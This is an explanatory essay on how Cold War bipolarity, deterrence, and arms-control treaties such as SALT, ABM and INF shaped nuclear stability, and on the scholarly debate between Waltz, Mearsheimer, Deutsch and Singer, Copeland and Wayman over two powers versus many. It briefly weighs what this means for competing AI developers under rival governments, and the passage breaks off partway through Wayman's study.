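# Bipolar nuclear stability and a multipolar field of AI developers

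## How two superpowers steadied the nuclear rivalry

From the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union dominated world politics. They built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons against each other but never fought a direct war. Political scientists call a system with two such powers bipolar and one with three or more multipolar, and many of them partly credit bipolarity for that peace. Each superpower knew who its rival was, could count the rival's forces and had one government to bargain with. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance now borrow heavily from this history, but advanced AI comes from several private companies under at least two rival governments. Whether the nuclear experience applies to AI depends on what kept the superpower rivalry stable, and the number of powers is only one possible explanation.

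### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. Suppose a first strike is worth G to the attacker, retaliation would do damage D, and the attacker puts the probability that the retaliation arrives at p. The threat deters if p × D is greater than G. Nuclear weapons made D enormous, and many commentators in the 1950s thought that was enough to deter an attack.

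In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that even if the Soviets had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were in hardened shelters at ten separate bases, a given bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack on it. To deter an attack, a country needs second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive the attack and still retaliate.

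Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms. It must survive the enemy's attack, and someone must still be able to decide to retaliate and pass on the order. The weapons must then reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation. Because the chances multiply, a bomber with a 90 percent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles would complete its mission only about 59 percent of the time. The attacker can also choose when to strike and focus on the weakest step. Wohlstetter thought deterrence feasible but precarious, and warned that the United States might lack it at critical points in the 1960s.

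Within a decade the American force looked much sturdier. Robert McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* as US Secretary of Defense, listed 1,000 underground Minuteman missile launchers, about 600 long-range bombers, and 41 Polaris submarines with 656 launchers, most of them under the sea at any given time. He defined "assured destruction" as the ability to do unacceptable damage to any aggressor, or combination of aggressors, even after absorbing a surprise attack. By his figures, the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of those would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He used "first-strike capability" to mean the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces, and said the Soviets did not have it and would not get it.

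Under mutual assured destruction, each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, so neither can gain by striking first. A missile shield gives the other side a reason to build more missiles, because it lowers the chance that their retaliation gets through. McNamara called this an "action-reaction phenomenon" (*U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, University of Toronto copy). He had made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey that June. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

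### The agreements, 1963 to 1991

The two governments began with a direct telegraph line between their capitals. Proposals for such a link went back to 1954, but PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work on nuclear disarmament, credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with finally prompting the agreement. The United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries came close to war while their leaders exchanged messages through slow channels. They signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, made each government responsible for the link on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. President Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

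The hotline gave American and Soviet leaders a quick way to explain themselves, though it did not limit weapons or reveal anything about either arsenal. One link was enough for two governments, but five would need ten links to give every pair the same private access, and in a crisis they would still have to work out whom to call first.

Limits on weapons took longer. President Lyndon Johnson announced on 1 July 1968 that the two sides would negotiate. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, which postponed the talks indefinitely (Russian Life, 2007). The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972.

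The Interim Agreement, or SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States kept its 1,054 land-based silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618, though the same organisation's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements Were Concluded* (2022) puts the Soviet figure at 1,607. By scrapping older launchers, the Americans could go up to 710 launch tubes on submarines and the Soviets up to 950. These ceilings favoured the Soviet Union, but the agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads per missile, where the United States was ahead. Two parties can agree to such an uneven trade because each has to compare itself with only one other. A third party with comparable forces would have wanted to know how the trade affected its own position.

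Leaving out warheads was a major gap, because both countries could keep enlarging their forces by fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets.

The other agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, followed McNamara's logic about shields. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, barred each side from defending its whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, and barred both sides from transferring missile defences to other states. The two sides could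 raise ambiguous activities in a Standing Consultative Commission. Either could withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

Each government was agreeing to leave most of its own population exposed, which makes sense only if the other's arsenal is the only one it needs to worry about. In September 1967, McNamara had explained why a heavy missile shield would provoke the Soviets, and in the same speech announced a light one, justified mainly by the missiles he expected China to build. To Moscow, a shield against a third country can easily look like the start of one against the Soviet Union.

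Under both agreements, each side would check the other by "national technical means", a euphemism mostly for spy satellites, rather than by sending inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with these means or deliberately hide weapons from them. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* traces how American officials came to trust satellites. The first successful CORONA satellite flew in August 1960 and returned its film to Earth in a capsule. GAMBIT satellites, from 1963, took closer pictures of fewer places. By 1968 analysts felt confident enough to state without qualification that the Soviets had started no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year, because CORONA would have photographed one. Film took days to reach an analyst, but satellites could still monitor silos because they are large and don't move.

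Limits on warheads were harder to verify. American officials considered a ban on MIRV tests, but the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites, could not produce a definition that anyone could verify. American spy satellites also released several re-entry capsules, and no observable feature reliably distinguished these from weapons. An officer at the office also noted that its representative among the negotiators needed to "temper the optimism" about what the satellites could do. SALT I capped the launchers that satellites could count, and the competition shifted to warheads.

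The small number of parties helped here too. Both superpowers had satellites they wanted to keep safe, so a mutual promise not to interfere with them benefited each side and required it to give up little. Each also had one main country to photograph, and even that was expensive. The Reconnaissance Office estimated that, in the worst case, monitoring a SALT agreement would raise planned launches from four to six a year for each of its two main types of camera satellite, and would cost an extra $144 million.

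On-site inspection came last, with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. The United States had proposed such inspection for more than thirty years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*. The treaty abolished all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the total as 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, and describes the treaty as the first to reduce nuclear arms.

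The inspection procedure made it hard to hide anything. Inspectors landed at a point of entry and had up to 24 hours to name the site they wanted to see. Their hosts then had nine hours to get them there, and the visit could last another 24. An official history from the Federation of American Scientists reports that in the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, and that between them they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items under the treaty's limits. Each side also posted up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that the Americans monitored the plant at Votkinsk in the Urals because it had once made the banned SS-20 and now made the SS-25, which was allowed but looked very similar. By mid-May 1991 both countries had destroyed the last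 of their banned missiles.

Inspections were rarer under an agreement with more members. The Stockholm Document of 1986 let 35 states send four-person teams to watch one another's large military exercises, but limited each state to one challenge inspection a year outside its own alliance. The states carried out five inspections in 1987, the agreement's first full year. Under the INF Treaty, the two superpowers carried out 145 in two months. The number of members probably explains only part of the gap, because inspecting exercises is different from inspecting missile bases. But two governments can trade access site for site, which would be hard for 35 to arrange.

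### How much of this came from there being two

The process was slow. The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. The hotline came eighteen years later, the first caps on launchers after twenty-seven years, and the first treaty to cut weapons after forty-two. The world got through the Cuban crisis before any of these now-admired measures existed.

The two superpowers also failed to agree on nuclear controls in 1946. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organisation a monopoly of all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews one analysis that attributes the refusal to Moscow's belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. The same analysis holds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only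 once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If that is right, having only two parties was not enough for agreement, because only the United States had the bomb in 1946 and the Soviet Union had little reason to accept restraint until it could threaten something in return. Even once both were vulnerable, they kept seeking an advantage, as the National Security Archive emphasises.

Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons by 1964, and in a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara defined assured destruction as the ability to destroy Soviet society, Chinese society, or both. The Cold War still counts as bipolar because political scientists define a pole as an actor strong enough that all the others must plan around it. Britain and France did not meet that standard, and China did not yet.

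Power polarity is the number of actors with top-rank capabilities, regardless of their alliances, while cluster polarity is the number of hostile camps. The two can differ, but during the Cold War both were roughly two, although China's break with Moscow made the number of camps less clear. The camps made arms control easier in practice. For example, American and Soviet inspectors under the INF Treaty also visited bases in Britain, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, none of which was a party to the treaty.

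"Stability" also has two meanings. For Kenneth Waltz, the theorist who did most to argue that two powers are safer than many, a system is stable as long as its structure persists, including the number of great powers. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer, who argued the opposite, called a system stable if no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. A nuclear war that ruined both superpowers but left them ahead of everyone else would meet Waltz's definition and fail Deutsch and Singer's. The reverse happened in 1991, when the bipolar structure disappeared without a major war. Deutsch and Singer's broader definition is the better one for assessing the risk of catastrophe.

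Waltz also distinguished two explanations for the Cold War's peace. He treated the number of great powers as part of the structure of international politics, and nuclear weapons as a change within states, perhaps the greatest such change in history. Both two superpowers and nuclear weapons were present for almost the entire Cold War, so the period's peace is not enough to determine which mattered more.

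### The comparison with AI

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, found 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Some study the early years of the bomb, when scientists could foresee it. Others propose institutions, very often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, or look to the regulation of nuclear power plants. A further group deals with strategy. Its best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from mutual assured destruction in 2025. Under MAIM, states would deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

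Critics in this literature consistently raise the same objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology, it consists largely of software, which is hard to monitor, private industry leads its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it supplies a vocabulary and shows which policies will not transfer to AI. That is a good reason to study the nuclear rivalry, but not a reason to expect the same outcome with AI.

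The Modern War Institute at West Point illustrates the point about monitoring with the first Soviet bomb test. The Soviet Union conducted the test in secret, but British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters in the following days and weeks. Some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. No similar physical evidence is likely to show when a rival first has a superintelligent AI, and some AI developers publish their models for anyone to use.

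In the nuclear case, governments owned the weapons, so each superpower knew who controlled the other's arsenal. AI companies build and run their own systems, while governments regulate them, buy from them and compete through them. The comparison leaves open how much of the Cold War's stability came from there being two powers, rather than from mutual vulnerability and weapons that could be counted by satellite. It also leaves open whether several companies under two rival governments amount to two poles or many.

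## Why two powers might be safer than many

Waltz argued for the stability of two powers in a 1964 article, *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, and reworked the argument as part of a general theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them, which political scientists call anarchy. Each state must therefore look after its own security, and when one becomes threatening, others try to match it. Waltz expected this balancing whether there were two great powers or ten, but he thought two would balance each other better.

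A state can balance against a rival by building up its own strength or by finding allies. With only two great powers, no ally is big enough to change the result much, so each relies on itself. With several, alliances can decide a war, and every government has to guess who will side with whom and how hard they will fight. Waltz thought such wrong guesses were the main danger in a world of many powers.

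In his 1964 article, Waltz sought to explain why Soviet and American hostility had stayed within bounds. With only two world powers, he argued, no region is too remote to matter, because each notices whatever the other gains. Each also watches the other's economy and technology as closely as its army. He took recurring crises as a good sign because they show that one side is resisting the other early, and he preferred a large crisis now to a small war later. Finally, the two powers were so far ahead of everyone else that they could absorb great shocks. For example, both stayed on top when China joined the Soviet camp and when it later left.

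These points conflict. If every region matters, the superpowers will fight over places of little value, but if allies hardly matter, they can stay out. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) take the second view, arguing that a superpower should defend a minor ally only in proportion to what it stands to lose, which is never much. They accept that American and Soviet leaders sometimes did more, and blame domestic politics and mistaken perceptions. Waltz considered overreaction a lesser evil than miscalculation, because overreaction wastes money and causes limited wars, while miscalculation can cause a general one. The wars in Korea and Vietnam were limited from the superpowers' point of view, but not for Koreans and Vietnamese.

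### Nine reasons from the economics of markets

Waltz used the economics of oligopoly, markets that a few large firms dominate, to argue that small groups manage their affairs better. He thought states resemble firms because each looks after itself and nobody plans the overall result. Chapter 7 of his book gives nine reasons why small groups do better, two about the size of firms and seven about their dealings with one another.

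| Subject | Waltz's reason |
|---|---|
| Firm size | Firms that are large relative to others survive more often, because they have more ways to protect themselves. |
| Firm size | Competing with large established firms takes a bigger investment, so fewer newcomers appear. |
| Bargaining | The cost of bargaining rises faster than the number of parties. |
| Bargaining | Each member of a larger group expects a smaller share of the gains, so it has less reason to pay for the bargaining. |
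| Bargaining | Larger groups tend to be more diverse, which makes agreement harder. |
| Enforcement | Each member of a smaller group has a larger stake in the system and more reason to help maintain it. |
| Enforcement | The cost of enforcing agreements and collecting the gains rises disproportionately with numbers. |
| Surveillance | The value of an agreement to each party changes over time, so all must keep watching one another, and this work grows faster than the group. |
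| Surveillance | Members of a larger group find it harder to predict and detect deals that others make at their expense. |

Much of the argument that two powers might be safer than many rests on the number of pairs. A group of n parties has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each party can deal with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Two parties form 1 pair, three form 3, six form 15 and ten form 45.

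Each member's share also shrinks as the group grows, which makes the problem worse. Suppose an agreement is worth B in total and the members split that value equally. With two members, each gets B/2 and has one partner to bargain with and watch. With ten, each gets B/10 and has nine partners, so the benefit per partner falls from B/2 to B/90.

That calculation applies when members have to divide a gain, as firms might divide the profit from a higher price. But each country gets the full benefit of avoiding a nuclear war, however many others share it, so Waltz's point about shares is weaker there, although any member of a large group can still enjoy the safety and leave the work to someone else. Counting pairs can also exaggerate the difficulty of reaching an agreement. The 35 states behind the Stockholm Document form 595 pairs, but they negotiated one document together. Surveillance is harder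 to pool, since a state may not trust what others tell it about a rival.

One of Waltz's two reservations about this argument was that "smaller is better" does not prove that two is best. He did not think safety rose steadily as the number of powers fell. Three might be worse than four, because two of the three can easily combine against the third and divide the spoils, while a victim in a group of four can still look for an ally. The case for two therefore needed a separate argument about military security, which he gave in chapter 8.

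His other reservation was that not everyone wants stability. Customers often pay more when a few firms can easily coordinate. In Europe, Cold War stability included Soviet control of the eastern half of the continent, under regimes that denied people basic freedoms. The political scientist John Mearsheimer acknowledges this in *Back to the Future* (1990) while defending the bipolar order.

### Relying on oneself and relying on allies

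Internal balancing means matching a rival through one's own efforts, such as building weapons or expanding the economy that pays for them. External balancing means gaining allies. Waltz considered internal balancing more reliable and precise. A government controls its own budget and can adjust it to what the rival does, while an ally has its own interests and may arrive late, do less than it promised or change sides.

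Waltz thought governments misjudge coalitions more often than single rivals. To assess one rival, a government must estimate that country's strength and will, but to assess a coalition it must also predict who will join, what each member will contribute and whether they will stay together. If a government faces four other great powers, and each might support it, oppose it or stand aside, there are 81 possible line-ups. Most are far-fetched, but with only two great powers the question hardly comes up. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz returned to this point and added that uncertainty about states' relative capabilities also multiplies as the number of powers grows.

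The superpowers had allies too, but could lose any one of them without serious harm. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, and the United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. Waltz used the episode to show how much freedom a superpower has. Britain and France depended on American protection far more than the United States depended on them, so it could discipline both without endangering itself.

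### 1914 and chain-ganging

The great powers of 1914 were not free to stay out of their allies' wars. Chain-ganging means being pulled into a conflict by an ally one cannot do without, and the outbreak of the First World War is Waltz's main example. Germany had to follow if Austria-Hungary went to war, because its ally's collapse would leave it alone in the middle of Europe. Russia likewise had to follow France, because a German victory over France would be a defeat for Russia as well. A state could not restrain a reckless ally by threatening to stay out, because carrying out the threat would cripple its own security.

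Europe in 1914 had five great powers, counting Britain, in two hostile camps, so its power polarity was five and its cluster polarity was about two. Waltz's argument concerns power polarity, and the two camps offered none of the safety he saw in two superpowers. So although most AI companies fall under two rival governments, that does not by itself bring the benefits of bipolarity.

Christensen and Snyder trace the tight commitments of 1914 to a belief that attackers would win quickly. Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for defeating France rapidly before campaigning against Russia. An earlier chief of staff, the elder Moltke, had preferred a limited attack on Russia and a defensive line against France, which might have confined a war to eastern Europe. The Schlieffen Plan turned any such war into a general one. It also left fewer German troops facing Russia in the opening weeks, so Germany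 depended more on Austria-Hungary and took more risks to preserve it.

France had given Russia only lukewarm support in a 1909 dispute over Bosnia, and Russia was just as lukewarm when France confronted Germany over Morocco in 1911. French leaders then decided that losing Russia was a greater danger than being drawn into its quarrels. When Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army in November 1912, Russia was short of military supplies. Its leaders tried to get France to refuse support, which would have excused their caution. Raymond Poincaré, the French leader, instead told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too.

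Russian planners also changed their minds. In 1910 they still wanted to finish mobilising before attacking Germany, which meant starting two weeks after the French. Once they expected the fighting in the west to be decided quickly, waiting looked too dangerous, and in August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was fully assembled. Germany moved two army corps from the western offensive, which perhaps helped France slightly at the battle of the Marne, but it destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Britain, protected by the Channel, sought a compromise until the last moment and at first committed only about four divisions.

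*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2011) argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that the First World War is not a case of it. Some of the evidence in Christensen and Snyder supports this objection. Chain-ganging should mean that an ally drags a state into a war it would rather avoid, but in 1912 the French were at least as keen as the Russians to stand up to Austria-Hungary. Some French officials even wanted war to begin in the Balkans, because Russia would then be certain to fight. They seem to have been choosing when to fight. Fear of losing an ally shaped that choice, so 1914 is still evidence that dependence on allies is dangerous, though weaker evidence than Waltz needed.

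### The 1930s and buck-passing

Buck-passing means leaving others to confront a shared threat. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, told the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, that this was Britain's opportunity to take the lead against Germany. Each of Germany's opponents hoped to contribute as little as possible, which let Hitler take on his victims one at a time.

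The delay was especially damaging in the case of Czechoslovakia. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the country's border regions. Christensen and Snyder write that Germany would have needed most of its army to defeat the 34 Czechoslovak divisions and their fortifications, leaving only eight divisions to face France. France would have had a seven-to-one advantage, and Germany's western defences were 5 percent complete. When France went to war over Poland a year later, Germany had 35 divisions available in the west and had increased its bunkers there from 517 to 11,283.

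France went to war in 1939 under worse conditions than those it had refused to fight under in 1938, because Britain had changed its position. Britain offered no help in 1938. By September 1939 it had promised to defend Poland and decided to enlarge its army, so French leaders expected a substantial British force within about six months. Britain would then bear much of the burden of defending France.

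Joseph Stalin was also passing the buck. In 1938 he promised to help Czechoslovakia if France did, but neutral Poland lay in the way and would have kept most Soviet troops out of the fighting. The following March he warned that the Soviet Union would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire. He expected France and Britain to hold out for a long time and exhaust Germany. When France collapsed in 1940, according to his successor Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin asked, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?"

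The same temptation would arise if several states could sabotage a dangerous AI project and each preferred that another take the risk.

### Predicting which mistake states will make

If a world of many powers can lead states to do either too much or too little for their allies, we can't predict which from the number of powers alone. Christensen and Snyder therefore add a second variable, whether leaders believe attackers or defenders have the advantage. Leaders who think attackers can win in weeks fear that an ally may be defeated before help arrives, so they commit themselves in advance and fight at full strength from the start. Leaders who think defenders can hold out believe they can safely wait, and that even a victorious aggressor will come out of the war weaker. Christensen and Snyder expect neither mistake when there are only two great powers, whatever leaders believe about attack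 and defence.

Leaders in both periods were almost exactly wrong about whether attack or defence had the advantage. Defenders had the advantage in 1914, while attackers had much better prospects in the late 1930s. Christensen and Snyder suggest that leaders generalised from the last big war, and that armies prefer offensive plans when civilians do not control them. Civilian control was much stronger in the 1930s.

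Their explanation holds up better than some obvious alternatives. Ideological distrust cannot explain why France and the Soviet Union failed to form a firm alliance, because republican France had allied with tsarist Russia. Russia also expected by 1914 that Germany would strike France first, but rushed to help anyway, so expecting someone else to be attacked first is not enough to make a state pass the buck.

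But cause and effect are harder to separate in the 1930s. Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, warned French politicians that attacking Germany's western defences would be "a modernized Somme", after the bloody battle of 1916, but told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder accept that the wish to pass the buck drove some of these estimates, though they also find a real belief that France and Britain together could hold Germany off, as they had in 1914–18. If leaders choose military estimates to suit a policy, those estimates explain less of the policy.

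Europe had several great powers before both world wars, so their number cannot explain why they behaved differently before each war. Christensen and Snyder conclude that policymakers can rarely choose how many great powers there are, but have somewhat more influence over military technology and what leaders believe about it.

### Mearsheimer's three reasons

In 1990, as the Cold War was ending, Mearsheimer argued that Europe would become substantially more prone to war if the superpowers withdrew from central Europe and their alliances dissolved, because the continent would again have several great powers. He credited the peace since 1945 to bipolarity, the superpowers' rough military equality, and their large nuclear arsenals, but said that nobody could state precisely how much each had mattered.

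One reason two powers might be safer than many is that fewer pairs of states can fight. Suppose every pair of great powers independently has a 1 percent chance of going to war in a given year. The chance of at least one war that year is then 1 percent with two powers, 3 percent with three, 14 percent with six and 36 percent with ten. The calculation assumes that the risk within each pair stays the same as the number of powers grows, which Deutsch and Singer disputed. It also counts all wars equally. Mearsheimer concedes that a war involving only one major power, or none, would probably do less damage than one between two major powers, but argues that small wars tend to spread.

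He also expects fewer wars among small states, because two dominant powers demand their allegiance and leave them little room to stay neutral. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies Christensen and Snyder's theory to present-day Asia and likewise expects rivalry between the United States and China to leave American allies less room to hedge.

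Mearsheimer also argues that imbalances of power are rarer when there are only two great powers. With several, two can gang up on a third state, as Germany and the Soviet Union did on Poland in 1939, or a strong state can bully a weak one, as Germany did with Czechoslovakia. Other states could combine to stop this, but each may try to shift the burden onto its allies, or hope that its rivals will wear each other out. Some will assume they are not a target. Diplomacy also takes time, and an aggressor may attack before the coalition is ready.

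When there are only two major powers, the weaker one has no major ally to turn to, so it has to build up its own strength, which tends to close the gap. The drawback of this internal balancing is an arms race like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. Two AI powers could each develop more capable systems as fast as they can.

The remaining reason is that states miscalculate less when there are only two powers. Two lasting rivals have only each other to study, and over time they learn how far they can push. In *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War* (1990), his *Atlantic Monthly* version of the argument, Mearsheimer lists the mistakes Germany made among several powers. Before 1914 it was unsure whether Britain would oppose its bid to dominate the continent, and it completely failed to foresee that the United States would. In 1939 it hoped that Britain and France would stay out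 of a war over Poland, and it again did not expect the Americans to enter the war.

The Cold War fits this claim reasonably well, but the two powers learned slowly. Mearsheimer counts a handful of major crises between 1945 and 1963, and no East–West crisis in Europe after that. He defines stability as the absence of wars and major crises, so by his definition those early years were partly unstable. Waltz, writing in 1964, thought the recurring crises helped keep the peace.

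Mearsheimer admits that no empirical study settles whether two powers are safer. The European system had several great powers from its beginnings until 1945, so its earlier history has no two-power period to compare. His case "rests chiefly on deduction", and he sees no obvious historical evidence against it. Yet he mentions two ancient rivalries in which two dominant powers went to war, Athens with Sparta and Rome with Carthage. He sets them aside because the surviving record is too incomplete to show whether they were typical.

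## The case for many powers and the historical evidence

The political scientists Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards many. Their conclusion was the opposite of Waltz's, whose first article on the subject appeared the same year. Like Waltz, they noticed that the number of pairs of powers grows faster than the number of powers, but they thought the extra pairs made war less likely.

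### Enemies on one issue, allies on another

When there are only two sides, every dispute sets the same opponents against each other, and each side comes to see the other simply as the enemy. With several powers, a government's opponent on one issue may be its ally on the next, which gives both a reason to hold back. Frank Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) gives the example of Egypt and Saudi Arabia. They fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s, but their shared hostility to Israel kept them closer than they would otherwise have been.

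States between the camps can also act as go-betweens. In 1968 the United States and North Vietnam both accepted a French offer to host their talks in Paris. Go-betweens can also propose peace terms that neither enemy would accept from the other. If every state belongs to one of two tight camps, no state can fill this role.

Wayman points out that governments can also exploit these ties. The Soviet Union and the Saudi monarchy each eased one conflict by intensifying another. The Soviet Union armed militant governments against Israel and so won influence in Arab countries that disliked communism. The Saudi monarchy, which felt threatened by Arab radicals, protected itself by helping to pay for the same struggle.

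### The arithmetic of attention

Deutsch and Singer also argued that governments have limited attention. If a government divides its attention evenly among its rivals in a system of n powers, each rival gets 1/(n − 1) of it, which is all of it with two powers, a quarter with five and a tenth with eleven. Deutsch and Singer proposed that a government must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before a quarrel can escalate towards war. If that minimum were 30 percent, an even split would still meet it with four powers, where each rival gets 33 percent, but not with five.

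Real governments concentrate on whoever worries them most. One of six powers could give 60 percent of its attention to a single rival, far over the minimum, and 10 percent to each of the other four.

More powers also mean more pairs that might fight, even when attention is split equally. Suppose two great powers, each giving the other its full attention, would fight once a century on average. The table shows how many wars to expect as the number of powers grows, under two assumptions about how much each pair's risk of war falls as the two powers pay less attention to each other.

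| Great powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Wars per century if risk is proportional to attention | Wars per century if risk depends on both sides' attention multiplied together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 45 | 11% | 5 | 0.56 |

If halving the attention two states give each other only halves their risk of war, adding powers makes war more common, because the number of pairs grows faster than the risk in each pair falls. Deutsch and Singer's argument requires the risk to fall faster than attention does. It would if war required both governments to be preoccupied with each other, so that their shares of attention multiply, or if quarrels ended without war whenever attention was below some minimum. Nobody has measured which of these three relationships is closest to the truth.

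The same problem affects their claim about arms races. They had in mind the model of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, in which each side builds weapons in response to what the other side has. Suppose one of two superpowers adds 100 missiles and the other responds with 80. With five powers, each of the other four might react a quarter as strongly and add 20. The first power would still face 80 new missiles, though no single rival would look as alarming. The race slows only if some of the others are friends or pay so little attention that they don't respond.

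Waltz accepted that with more powers, governments would pay less attention to each one, but he thought this made war more likely because distracted governments misjudge their rivals. The Cold War gives him some support. Mearsheimer notes that over the years the superpowers reached understandings about Austria and Berlin, banned secretly moving large nuclear forces close to the other side, and set rules for encounters between their navies. He argues that shifting coalitions would have forced them to keep starting again. Close attention seems to have led to dangerous crises at first and to better management of the rivalry later, so both sides of this argument may be right about different periods.

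Deutsch and Singer also made fairly modest claims for a system of many powers. In their model, even that system eventually destroys itself, only more slowly than a tight two-power one. They hoped that a gradual shift to more powers, with the spread of nuclear weapons under control, would allow time to find a better basis for world order. In a footnote, they set aside the effects of any radical change in weapons, which is a large exclusion for an argument about the nuclear age.

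### Mixed systems and declining powers

Richard Rosecrance, another political scientist, thought in 1966 that bipolar and multipolar systems both had drawbacks. As Michael Haas summarises his view in *International Subsystems* (1970), two powers politicise everything, have many crises and get into spirals of hostility. Systems with more powers have fewer arms races but more conflicts, with outcomes that are harder to predict. Rosecrance therefore recommended a "bi-multipolar" system, in which two leading powers would restrain conflicts elsewhere while other major states mediated between them.

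One item on Rosecrance's list, that two opposed powers could not reach a détente, looked wrong three years later, when the superpowers opened the SALT talks. Wayman's more basic objection is that Rosecrance treats his mixed system as a halfway point on a single scale from two powers to many, even though how many states are strong and how they line up are separate questions.

Dale Copeland, a later critic of Waltz, argues that a two-power system is especially dangerous when one of the two is in decline. A declining power expects to be weaker in any future war, so it may prefer to fight now. In a two-power system it has to defeat only one rival, but if there are several great powers, the others may join the war against it or stay out while the fighting exhausts it.

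Suppose the declining power has a strength of 100 and its rival has 95 and is growing. If they are the only two powers, each has a roughly even chance of winning a war now, and the winner dominates the system. Suppose there are also three bystanders with a strength of 80 each. If the declining power wins but loses half its strength, it is left with 50 and faces three stronger states. It would therefore need a much bigger lead over its rival for war to look attractive.

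Some of Mearsheimer's history fits this. He traces most general wars among many powers to a leading state that hoped to beat the others one at a time, such as Napoleonic France or Germany in both world wars. He writes that in 1914 Germany was stronger than any single European rival.

Copeland's argument also casts doubt on one advantage Mearsheimer sees in having two powers, the weaker one's tendency to catch up, because in Copeland's account a leading power that expects to be overtaken is the one most likely to attack. The superpowers' second-strike forces removed most of the temptation to attack, but it would remain in a rivalry without such forces.

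### Wayman's test

Wayman suspected that Waltz was partly talking about something different from Deutsch and Singer. Waltz's argument was about power polarity, which is the number of states with top-rank capabilities. Deutsch and Singer's argument about cross-cutting ties and go-betweens was about cluster polarity, which is the number of hostile camps. Europe in the Second World War had many strong powers in two camps, while by the early 1970s it had two dominant powers and somewhat looser alignments.

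He expected wars to stay small when two powers dominate, because neither needs its allies enough to follow them into war. He also expected more war overall when states are clustered into two camps. He circulated these hypotheses before analysing any data, so he could not fit them to the results.

The data came from the Correlates of War project, which compiles statistics on wars and alliances. Wayman took measurements about every five years from 1815 to 1965 for a group of major powers whose number varied between four and eight. He then measured the amount of war over the next five years in nation-months, where one nation-month is one country at war for one month.

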